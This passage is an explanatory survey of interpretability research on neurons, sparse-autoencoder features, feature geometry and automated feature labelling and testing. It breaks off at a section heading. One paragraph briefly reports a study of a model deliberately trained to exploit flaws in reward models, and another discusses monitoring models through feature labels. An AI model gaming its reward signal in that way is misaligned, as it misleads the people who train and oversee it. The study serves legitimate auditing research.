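Next, they traced which earlier neurons drove each of these strong activations and which later neurons used it. They call this pattern of influence a subcircuit. They then clustered each neuron's subcircuits into modes, each of which is one computational role. Two texts on different topics can belong to the same mode if the network processes them in the same way. This resembles Shea's suggestion of measuring distances by their effect on the next layer, except that the clustering also depends on what caused the activation. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for "Colorado"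 also had a rare mode for "Tornado".

AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. To score the simulation, the researchers switched the neuron off, which increased the model's error, then put the simulated activations in its place and measured how much of the increase this removed. Simulations from a typical description removed 73% of what the best possible simulation could. If switching off a neuron added 1 to the error and the best possible simulation could remove 0.8, a typical one would remove about 0.58. The descriptions could also be used to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

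### What counts as one job

The number of jobs a neuron has depends on how weak an activation still counts. Cammarata describes a neuron whose strong activations are about the Titanic, while weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines. With invented activation strengths, the count could go like this:

| Weakest activation counted | Topics included | Jobs if each topic counts | Jobs if related topics count as one |
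|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | the Titanic | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | the Titanic, other voyages | 2 | 1 (sea travel) |
| 1 | the Titanic, other voyages, steam engines | 3 | 1 (travel in the age of steam) |

Cammarata acknowledges both choices and warns against treating 90% as a precise figure. The figure depends, for instance, on whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. The ablation by Tigges and colleagues gives a reason to concentrate on strong activations, but no rule for grouping topics. Responding to "Colorado" and "tornado" could count as two jobs, or as the single job of detecting words that end in "-ado".

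How many jobs a neuron seems to have also depends on whether one looks at its inputs or its output. An automated tool had given the Titanic neuron several unrelated jobs because it considered only the preceding text, but often the neuron was detecting that "boat" came next. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives a clearer example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron promotes the token "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. It has two jobs if judged by topic but only one if judged by output. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Because a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, counting by output will usually give fewer jobs than counting by input.

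Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured the effect of the threshold by testing how well an automated judge could tell one unit's examples from those of other units. Neurons did about as well as learned features on examples from their strongest activations, but clearly worse on examples from the whole range. A neuron's broader activations formed several coherent clusters. The discouraging results of 2023 and the optimistic ones of 2026 therefore partly concern different activations, as well as different models and tools.

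### Objections to the neuron results

The figure of 92.2% excludes the shared expert, a part of each MLP block that processes every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, reports that when the shared expert's neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8%. If all active neurons are ranked together, keeping the top 12% is enough to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

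The reply also compared 23 open models by the number of neurons they need on each token to stay within the same limit. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. A complete explanation of one prediction in the largest model would therefore involve about 286,000 activations. The larger number does not make individual neurons harder to label, but good labels alone do not explain how the activations combine.

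Another objection is that expert neurons may look unusually selective because researchers test them only on the tokens that the router sends to them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with k-means clustering made neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. This may not be true of Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on which token the router receives.

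The choice of text matters as well. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that an interpretation is most valuable where a model does something new, and proposes tests on gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A neuron that does one thing on ordinary text might do another on these. A 2.9% rise in average loss could also hide serious damage to a rare ability.

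Other critics doubt that the results change much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant update. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. That estimate is compatible with having good labels for most neurons. Cammarata concedes that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

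### What directions add

Good labels for neurons don't show that neurons are better units than other directions, particularly since annotators have also found coherent patterns in the top examples for random directions. Tigges and colleagues included random directions as baselines. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead checked whether a method that can return any direction returns neurons.

Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input. One study called a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder weights and decoder direction both matched the same neuron with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these features were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. They were rare in early layers.

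Neuron features were also far more stable. The shares below are calculated from the counts Shabalin and Piotrowski report for one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

| Features in the transcoder | Neuron features that returned with another seed | Other features that returned |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | about 9% |
| 1 million | 91% | about 1% |

This suggests that the stable part of a dictionary may largely be a copy of the network's own neurons. The low figures for other features are weaker evidence that those features are unreal. In one of the TopK transcoders, the encoder weights of these features still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their random starting values, so runs with different starts would learn different features even if the network contained features other than its neurons. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most of the live features moved away from their starting values, and many features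 in such transcoders recurred without matching a neuron.

The training loss does not show which unit is right either. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized a transcoder's encoder at neuron directions, 92% of its features ended up with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after a random initialization. The transcoder reached the same loss from both starting points, but faster from the neuron directions.

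Directions still capture some things that neurons miss. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the feature and the neuron that best detected each phrase, then looked at the text that activated each most. The transcoder feature fired on the right phrase 76% of the time. Neurons almost never did in the main comparison, but did for 20% of phrases in a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons. For the colour red, Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons, whereas transcoder features that combined two to four neurons responded to red alone. It is unclear how far the model uses these cleaner directions. After a small trained correction, keeping only the strongest neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though transcoders reconstructed the block's output more accurately.

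### Groups of neurons

Sometimes the natural unit is a group of neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. They recorded the most influential neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on each of ten million prompts, linked those that appeared together unusually often, and divided the resulting graph into communities.

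One community makes the model continue "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Its core is six neurons, each in a different layer. Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of removing neurons by KL divergence, which is 0 when the next-token probabilities stay the same. Removing the six gave a median of 4.99. Keeping the six and removing all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except four that rank among the most important on more than 20% of prompts, gave a median of only 0.053. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage because the others made up for it, so an experimenter who tested them one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

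The communities explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, and at least twelve layers' contributions on 3.3%. The researchers still had to choose how finely to divide the network. They used six settings and pooled the results, so communities can overlap and one may contain another.

### Features that need several dimensions

The neurons for "an" belong together because they do the same job. In other cases, several numbers belong together because each is incomplete without the others. Suppose a layer places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, about 51.4° apart, with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). These two days have the same first number, so it cannot distinguish them, and no single direction gives the cyclic order of the days.

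To count forward by *m* days, the network can rotate the vector (*x*, *y*) by θ = 51.4° × *m*:

*x*′ = *x* cos θ − *y* sin θ

*y*′ = *x* sin θ + *y* cos θ

Each new number generally depends on both old ones, so the two axes do not act as separate features. Two separate features can also span a plane, as royalty and femaleness do in the invented layer for "king" and "queen", but a word can have either without the other. On the circle, however, *x* limits *y* to at most two values.

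Real networks seem to use circles in arithmetic. Shilov and colleagues describe work by Feucht and colleagues, who found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that perform base-10 addition, including in questions about weekdays, months and hours. The neurons form groups that represent numbers as positions in cycles of different lengths. A cycle of length 10 would put 3 and 13 at the same point. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that matched these neurons, and removing the features' contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. This is good evidence that the model uses the cycles, but they need not be the ones a person would expect, since a model can answer questions about weekdays with base-10 addition rather than a circle of seven days.

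### How a sparse autoencoder cuts a circle

A sparse autoencoder has to represent the circle of weekdays with separate latents, which it can do in several ways. For example, two dictionaries, each with four latents spaced 90° apart, both reconstruct all seven days exactly, although the second is rotated by one day from the first. The table shows how strongly each day activates each latent.

| Latent | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
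|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 1, Tuesday 0.62, Sunday 0.62 | Tuesday 1, Monday 0.62, Wednesday 0.62 |
| 2 | Wednesday 0.97, Tuesday 0.78, Thursday 0.43 | Thursday 0.97, Wednesday 0.78, Friday 0.43 |
| 3 | Thursday 0.90, Friday 0.90, Wednesday 0.22, Saturday 0.22 | Friday 0.90, Saturday 0.90, Thursday 0.22, Sunday 0.22 |
| 4 | Saturday 0.97, Sunday 0.78, Friday 0.43 | Sunday 0.97, Monday 0.78, Saturday 0.43 |

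Each dictionary represents the week with 13 activations that add up to about 8.88. If all days are equally common, the two dictionaries have the same loss, so which one training finds depends on chance. But their labels would differ. Someone might call the fourth latent in the first dictionary "weekend", while the closest latent in the second is the one for Friday and Saturday. The cosine similarity between these two latents is 0.78, so they would count as the same feature under the usual threshold of 0.7.

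A dictionary with room for seven latents can give each day its own latent. The activations then add up to only 7, so an L1 penalty favours this solution. A continuous quantity, such as the time of day, has no separate points to assign latents to, so the choice of latents stays arbitrary, as it does for any evenly filled circle.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and Rager, 2026) develops a general theory of these cases. A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface. An autoencoder can capture one globally, with a small group of latents that together span the space containing it, as the four weekday latents do. It can also capture one locally, with latents that each cover a small piece. In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found a fragmented mixture of the two, which they call dilution.

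Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* illustrates dilution with a curve for temperature in a real model. One latent, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", fires at one end of the curve, and another, for extreme heat, fires at the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither indicates that the latents belong to the same scale.

To recover the whole shape, Goodfire records which latents fire on which inputs, clusters latents whose firing patterns depend on one another, and examines the space that each cluster spans. Goodfire found several manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B this way. Researchers also have to check where the activation vectors lie within that space, because it can include points outside the shape. The four weekday latents, for example, span a whole plane, including a centre that represents no day. Even when the vectors form a clear curve, showing that the network computes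 with it takes an intervention like the one on addition.

### Is "weekend" one feature?

Suppose a neuron fires strongly on Saturday and Sunday and weakly on Friday. It has a single function if we set the threshold high enough to exclude Friday and count "weekend" as one concept. Retraining a sparse autoencoder doesn't change the neuron, so only its description is uncertain.

If the unit is a direction, "weekend" is one feature in the first dictionary, not a feature in the second, and two features in a dictionary of seven latents. Retraining can reveal this difference, but the loss can't be used to decide which dictionary is right.

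If the unit is the circle, there is one feature with seven possible values, and "weekend" is part of it. That would be too coarse if the network also used the weekend separately, for example to predict when offices are closed. An experimenter could look for a direction that changes those predictions without changing how the network counts days. If such a direction exists, the network has a feature for "weekend" as well as the circle.

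## How is a feature given a name?

Neurons and latents have a position in a list but no name. Because a single dictionary can hold more than 100,000 latents, researchers normally have a language model, called the explainer, write the labels. They give it only a small sample of the inputs that activate a feature, so the label depends heavily on which inputs they select. Newer methods use the feature's effect on the model's output, or have a model interpret the feature's direction without any examples.

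### From lists of concepts to free text

Automatic naming began with image classifiers. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) gathered images in which people had marked 1,197 visual concepts, such as colours, materials and objects. For each neuron, they compared the image regions that produced the top 0.5% of its activations with the regions that showed each concept. The score was the area the two sets of regions shared, divided by the total area they covered together. If a neuron's regions and the regions showing dogs share 40,000 pixels and together cover 500,000, the score for "dog" is 0.08. They named each neuron after its best-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04. Because this threshold is so low, a neuron can be named "dog" even if most of what activates it is something else.

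Raters accepted 71% of these names for neurons that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, compared with 91% of the names that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of these names, because the list contained too few of the simple colours and textures that those neurons respond to, and 82% of the human-written ones.

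When names must come from a fixed list of concepts, a feature may match none of them. When Bau and colleagues rotated the axes of a layer at random, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Annotators working without a list have found patterns even for random directions, though in other models.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) replaced the list with free text. Its method, MILAN, gives a captioning model the images that activate a neuron most, with the active regions highlighted. The training data, according to *DeViL* (2023), consisted of more than 50,000 human descriptions, based on the top 15 images for each neuron. MILAN chooses the description *s* with the highest pointwise mutual information, which in its basic form is

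log *p*(*s* | images) − log *p*(*s*)

The second term penalises phrases that people would use for almost any neuron. Suppose people would write "animal" for 20% of such image sets and for 10% of all neurons, a ratio of 2. If they would write "dog's nose" for 5% of these sets but only 0.1% of all neurons, the ratio is 50, so MILAN ranks "dog's nose" higher. *CoSy* (2024) points out that the method is hard to apply beyond the dataset of descriptions it was built on.

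In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) needed no such dataset, because GPT-4 could already describe text. To label the neurons in GPT-2, they ran about 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through the model and showed GPT-4 the five that activated each neuron most. They noticed early on that the labels tended to be too broad.

### The standard pipeline

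Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted this procedure to sparse autoencoders. Their version has six steps:

1. Run the model on a corpus, in their case 10 million tokens of general text.
2. Record how strongly each latent activates on each token.
3. For each latent, choose 40 snippets of 32 tokens that activate it.
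4. Mark the tokens on which the latent fires and list their activation strengths after the snippet.
5. Ask the explainer, here Llama 3.1 70B, for a concise description of the pattern.
6. Store the answer as the latent's label.

Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling at about $200 per million latents. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, hosts many labels, and later projects often reuse them. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, reused 61,521 existing labels for a dictionary of 65,536 latents. When they compared several models' answers, they relabelled the 200 latents that differed most before drawing conclusions.

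### A worked example

Suppose that a latent produces the following activations. Bold type marks the tokens on which it fires.

| | Snippet | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Snow **delayed** the 8:15 train | 9.4 |
| 2 | A strike **delayed** our flight by two hours | 9.1 |
| 3 | Fog **delayed** the morning ferry | 8.8 |
| 4 | The judge **postponed** the verdict until May | 5.2 |
| 5 | They **put back** the wedding by a month | 4.6 |
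| 6 | The rocket launch **slipped** to Thursday | 3.1 |
| 7 | Rain **held up** the start of the match | 2.7 |
| 8 | The band cancelled the concert | 0 |
| 9 | She moved the meeting forward to Monday | 0 |
| 10 | The train left on time | 0 |

An explainer given only the first three snippets might write "delays to public transport". This fits all three but not the verdict, the wedding, the launch or the match. Given the first seven, it might write "disruptions and changes to planned events". That covers every activating snippet, but also the cancelled concert and the earlier meeting. All ten snippets together support a narrower name, "an event happening later than planned".

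The last three snippets are near misses, which resemble the activating snippets but don't activate the latent. A random snippet such as "Add two eggs and stir" wouldn't have helped, because it already falls outside "disruptions and changes to planned events".

### Choices that shape the label

Paulo and colleagues compared labels based on the text snippets that activate a latent most strongly with labels based on snippets of all activation strengths. They tested each label by having a second model use it to sort snippets into activating and non-activating ones. For one latent, the strongest examples led to a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range led to a broader label that also covered zones, cushions, the word "buff" and the television character Buffy. The second model was right 74% of the time with the narrow label and 93% with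 the broad one. For another latent, the strongest examples gave a clear label about food and leftovers, which scored 89%. The wider sample gave a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 54%, barely better than guessing.

Labels based on the whole range of activations did better on average, but whether they are better for a particular purpose depends on whether the weak activations matter. In the model Tigges and colleagues studied, most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations. If the same is true of the buffer latent, the narrow label may describe most of what the latent contributes, even though the label misses many of the snippets on which the latent fires.

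Jiang and colleagues show the explainer ten random phrases that activate a latent and ten random phrases that don't. Most latents fire on less than 0.1% of text, so random non-activating phrases are seldom close to activating them. Paulo and colleagues suggest testing labels with counterexamples taken from latents with similar directions, and cite findings that many labels fail to distinguish a latent from its neighbours. The same counterexamples could also help an explainer write labels. They might even expose absorption, as in the latent that fires on words beginning with S but not on "short".

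Near misses also help meet Shea's requirement that the shared property distinguish a cluster from others, but no choice of snippets can ensure that the property is relevant to the task.

**Corpus.** A latent that never fires on the chosen text gets no label. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15% never fired on the 10 million tokens used. This share fell to 5% when Paulo and colleagues used longer passages, and to 1% when they used a corpus closer to the autoencoder's training data. For the latents that did fire, the labels were about equally good with either corpus.

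**Context length** made little difference within the range Paulo and colleagues tested. But they expect 32 tokens to be too few for latents that track something over a long passage, such as who is speaking in a dialogue that began a page earlier.

A stronger explainer brought little improvement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels scored about the same as Llama 3.1 70B's, and both were similar to labels written by a person. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two characteristic mistakes that explainers still make. Some labels miss a shared surface pattern, such as a common word ending, and others miss a shared context, such as a topic or tone. The paper also reports that different explainers often give the same feature contradictory labels.

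Two labels can differ only in wording, as when "mentions of dogs" and "canine terms" describe the same latent. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) has the explainer write labels in a structured language instead of free prose. These labels were as accurate as free-prose ones, and more concise and consistent.

### Labels from a feature's effect on the output

Everything so far concerns what activates a feature. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguishes two meanings of a label such as "years". The label can mean that a neuron activates on all text that refers to years and on no other text. It can also mean that the model uses the neuron to process years, so that changing the neuron's activation would change how the model processes them. GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons did poorly when tested in the second sense.

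A feature's effects can be simpler to describe than the inputs that activate it. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. It activates wherever such words are likely to come next, and those contexts have no other simple description.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, label features by their effects in two ways. The first, VocabProj, uses the model's unembedding matrix *W*, which turns the final activation vector into a score for every possible next token. Applying it directly to a feature's direction *d* gives

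scores = *W* · norm(*d*)

where "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before this step. The explainer then receives the 50 highest- and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. In the invented layer for "king" and "queen", the royalty direction is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). If the row of *W* for "Majesty" is (2, 2, 1) and the row for "she" is (1, −2, 2), then, ignoring the rescaling, royalty adds 3 to the score of "Majesty" and nothing to that of "she".

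The second method, TokenChange, includes the effects of the layers between the feature and the model's output, which VocabProj leaves out. It runs the model on 32 short random prompts, once normally and once with the feature fixed at a high activation, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most on average.

The difference from ordinary labels can be large. One feature fires mainly on text about business and competition, but amplifying it promotes the concept of war. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that it stands for war in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". They compared the two kinds of label for 100 features from Gemma 2 2B:

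- In 41 cases the labels were similar.
- In 23 the output label was a more general version of the input label.
- In another 23 the two described different aspects that made sense together.
- In the remaining 13 they had no clear connection.

Example-based labels were better at predicting what activates a feature, and output-based labels were usually better at identifying text that the model generated while the feature was amplified. Labels based on both kinds of evidence did best overall, beating the best single method by 6 to 10 points for Gemma 2.

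Output-based methods can also label latents that never fired on the corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output labels and tokens of 1,850 such "dead" latents to write prompts that might activate them. The prompts activated 62% of the latents trained on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, but only 9% of those trained on MLP blocks. Most of the successful prompts contained only the start-of-text marker and one other token. Because such prompts are unlike ordinary text, the result shows that the latents can fire but is weaker evidence that their labels are right.

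Output-based labels are limited to concepts that the model's tokens express, so a feature for position in a sentence is hard to describe. VocabProj is also less reliable in early layers, where a feature's direct effect on the next token may have little to do with its role.

### Labels from weights alone

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, apply the same calculation to a latent's encoder and decoder, without a corpus or an explainer. They multiply the encoder weights by the model's embedding matrix, which contains a vector for each input token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that should activate the latent. They also multiply the decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, as in VocabProj, to find which tokens the latent promotes.

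The result is a list of tokens, which often makes the feature's meaning clear. For one latent in Gemma 2 9B, the list includes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "coldest". Liu and Deng count a latent as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. By this standard, about a quarter of the latents in the Gemma 2 models are semantic on the output side.

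That proportion depends partly on the thresholds. For each of the three measures, Liu and Deng used the median of one chosen layer. The pattern across layers is more robust. In Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all the latents that respond to particular input tokens are in the first third of the model. The share that promote coherent sets of output tokens rises from almost zero in the first layers to more than half in the last.

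To check the output lists, Liu and Deng switched off semantic latents and measured how much the score of each list's top token changed. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer. For comparable latents without a coherent list, it was between 0.02 and 0.13. This test confirms the predicted effects but does not check the claims about which tokens activate a latent.

A latent that doesn't favour a coherent list of words may still have a clear role. For instance, it may affect attention, the process by which a language model draws information from earlier tokens. Such a latent could be essential because it helps the model attend to the subject of a sentence. Liu and Deng compare each decoder direction with the weights that determine which tokens the next attention layer draws information from.

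### Steering a model and asking what it sees

Models that process both images and text offer another way to describe a feature's effect in words. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) feed such a model a plain white image. While its vision component processes the image, they add one latent's direction at every position. They then prompt the language component to describe the image and use its answer as the label.

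Labels from top images often name whatever usually appears beside the feature, a mistake that steering avoids. One such label was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering described the same feature as dense, thin branches with small dark berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 latents on which the two methods differed most. In Gemma 3, labels from top images described a background feature as an animal in 125 cases when a heatmap marked the active region and in 23 when a mask hid everything else, but labels from steering never did. Because they chose latents on which the methods disagreed, the mistake is probably less common overall.

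Ferrando and colleagues also had an image generator draw pictures from each label and checked whether they activated the latent more than random photographs did. For Gemma 3, the probability that they did was 0.68 for labels produced by steering and 0.72 or 0.79 for labels produced from top images, depending on how the active region was highlighted. Showing the model the top images while also steering it raised the probability to 0.79 or 0.84. The test measures how well a label predicts what triggers the latent, which gives labels based on triggering images an advantage, but the improvement from combining the methods suggests that steering adds information that the images lack.

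### Labels from experiments

An agent can test its ideas about a feature by writing new text and checking whether the feature fires, which an explainer limited to a fixed set of snippets cannot do. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent proposes competing hypotheses about a feature, tests them on targeted prompts and revises them. On Gemma 2 models, this produced better labels than a single pass did, along with a record of the tests behind each label. Tigges and colleagues used agents in a similar way to label neurons.

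For the delay latent, an agent could start with the hypotheses "delays to public transport" and "events happening later than planned", then test the sentence "The dentist postponed my appointment". If the latent fires, the first hypothesis is too narrow. The agent can also write its own near misses rather than relying on the corpus for them. However, it tests only the possibilities it generates, and extra rounds of testing take more compute than a single request to an explainer.

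### Models trained to name a direction

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train a language model to name a latent from its direction alone. They give the model a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation and, at one layer, change the activation vectors of part of the prompt:

*h*′ = *h* + α*nd*

Here *h* is the original activation vector, *d* is the latent's direction scaled to length one, *n* is the average length of the activation vectors in that part of the prompt, and α sets the strength. The later layers are then trained to produce the latent's existing label from Neuronpedia, using between 12,000 and 48,000 latents whose labels passed a quality filter. After training, the model can name new latents without a corpus. With an extra linear map, it can also name latents from other models.

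At an early layer, the largest version, based on Gemma 3 27B, agreed with the Neuronpedia label for 56% of new latents with high-quality labels. At the latest layer tested, agreement was about 25%. For the smallest model, it was below 20% at every layer.

Meng and colleagues argue that a label derived from a feature's direction is less superficial than one derived from examples. But their model was trained on example-based labels and is scored on how well it reproduces them. If the Neuronpedia label for the delay latent were "delays to public transport", the correct answer, "an event happening later than planned", might count as a mistake. The experiment shows that directions contain enough information to predict many existing labels, which reduces the work of labelling, but not that the new labels are more accurate.

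### Describing a whole activation vector

A natural language autoencoder does without single features altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed it at the AI company Anthropic. It consists of two language models, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns one activation vector *h* into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor, which sees only those paragraphs, tries to recover the vector. Training reduces

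|*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))|²

where *V* is the verbalizer and *R* the reconstructor. The error has the same form as a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error, but a text takes the place of the list of active latents.

Without preparation, the verbalizer produces nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both parts on summaries in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, guesses what a language model might be considering at a given point in a text. After this initial training, reconstructions account for 30–40% of the variance in the activation vectors. Reinforcement learning then raises this to 60–80% by rewarding the verbalizer for texts that allow a better reconstruction.

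The main advantage of a description is that it can express ideas for which no dictionary has a latent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared a sparse autoencoder with a natural language autoencoder on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The sparse autoencoder, trained on general text, had a latent for one symptom, adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the underlying idea of reward-model bias. The natural language autoencoder did describe that idea. However, its verbalizer began as a copy of the model being studied, so the idea may have come partly from the verbalizer's own weights rather than from the activation vector.

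Researchers can also test a description by editing it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, edited related words to match, and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

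However, the descriptions often contain false statements. For example, a description may name a particular historical source when the text only concerns the same period as that source. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that for the Opus 4.6 version, 64% of claims about the theme of a text were true, but only 24% of claims about details were.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions. For the same post, researchers trained natural language autoencoders on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and asked Claude to write false guesses for the warm start of one of them. Only 0.7% of that version's claims were true, but it still accounted for 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the normal version. Even in the normal version, the share of true claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% after reinforcement learning.

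One likely reason is that the false descriptions still quoted the last token correctly, which matters a great deal for the reconstruction. A false claim can also help the reconstructor, as when a mention of the wrong king still indicates that the text is about a dynasty. The smaller model and training set may have made the results worse than they would be for a large model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust themes more than details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens more than isolated ones. They also check important findings by other methods.

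Natural language autoencoders describe activation vectors instead of single features. If the descriptions of two vectors both mention delays, the method does not show that the same part of each vector was responsible. Researchers also have no unit to count, switch off or match with a unit in another model. Describing one vector takes about 500 tokens, so covering every token of a long conversation is impractical. These autoencoders therefore seem best suited to suggesting what to look for, while labelled latents are more useful for checking large amounts of text for something already known.

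### Trigger, effect and meaning

A feature's label can describe what triggers the feature, what it does downstream, or what it represents. Suppose a feature labelled "delay" makes the model more likely to produce "sorry", "apologise" and "inconvenience". The label "an event happening later than planned" would describe its trigger, and "apologies" would describe its effect. The feature may represent either a delay or something that calls for an apology.

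The ten snippets aren't enough to decide between the two labels. A better test would use cases that fit only one of them, such as a welcome postponement and a waiter who spills soup on a customer. If the latent fires on the postponement but not on the soup, "delay" is the better label. Harding's criteria also require the model to use the information, for example to work out when a late train will arrive, and changing the latent should change that answer in the right way.

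| Source of the label | What it can support |
|---|---|
| Activating snippets or images | The trigger, within the corpus used |
| Encoder weights | The trigger, if it consists of particular tokens |
| Decoder weights, including VocabProj | A prediction of the direct effect on the next token |
| TokenChange or steering | The effect, at the strength tested |
| Agents' experiments | The trigger, and the effect if the agent also changes the feature |
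| A model trained on existing labels | Whatever those labels supported, less reliably |
| A natural language autoencoder | A hypothesis about what a whole activation vector represents |

No method in the table can establish on its own what a feature represents. Researchers need evidence of both what activates the feature and what effect it has, from cases where competing interpretations imply different results.

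Users of a database that stores only one phrase per feature can't see these differences. If they monitored a model for talk of armed conflict using the feature labelled "war" by its outputs, they would get alerts about bidding contests. The model would produce text about war if they amplified the same feature because its input label mentions business.

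## How is a name tested, and what can a good score hide?

Most labels are predictions about when a feature fires. To test a label, researchers give it to a judge, usually a second language model that has not seen the feature's activations, and compare the judge's predictions with those activations. The score also depends on which texts are in the test, so a label can score almost perfectly on easy texts and still be wrong most of the time in practice.

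### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation in 2023 to test their labels for the neurons of GPT-2. It has four steps:

1. Choose ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five at random.
2. Give the judge the label and the excerpts, but not the activations.
3. Have the judge predict the neuron's activation on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
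4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The correlation is 1 if the predicted and actual activations rise and fall exactly in step, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose the invented delay latent, which fires when an event happens later than planned, has activations of 0, 9, 0 and 0 on "Snow delayed the train". A judge given the label "delays to public transport" might predict 0, 8, 0 and 4, because "train" also fits the label. The correlation is then 0.87. Bills and colleagues labelled roughly 300,000 neurons, but only about 1,700 had labels that scored 0.8 or more.

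Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues introduced two tasks that take less compute for testing the labels of sparse autoencoder latents. In detection, the judge reads whole excerpts and picks out those in which the latent fires. In fuzzing, some tokens are highlighted, and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activate the latent. The two tasks catch different mistakes. A judge given the label "news about travel" could often detect the delay latent's excerpts among random ones, but would have no reason to prefer a highlight on "delayed" to one on "train".

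Average scores are now high. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested labels for 200 latents in Gemma 2 2B. For each label, the judge sorted 50 excerpts that activated the latent from 50 random excerpts that did not. It was right about 90% of the time. Tigges and colleagues report 95% accuracy for their neuron descriptions, also from a comparison with random text.

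### Rare features and easy negatives

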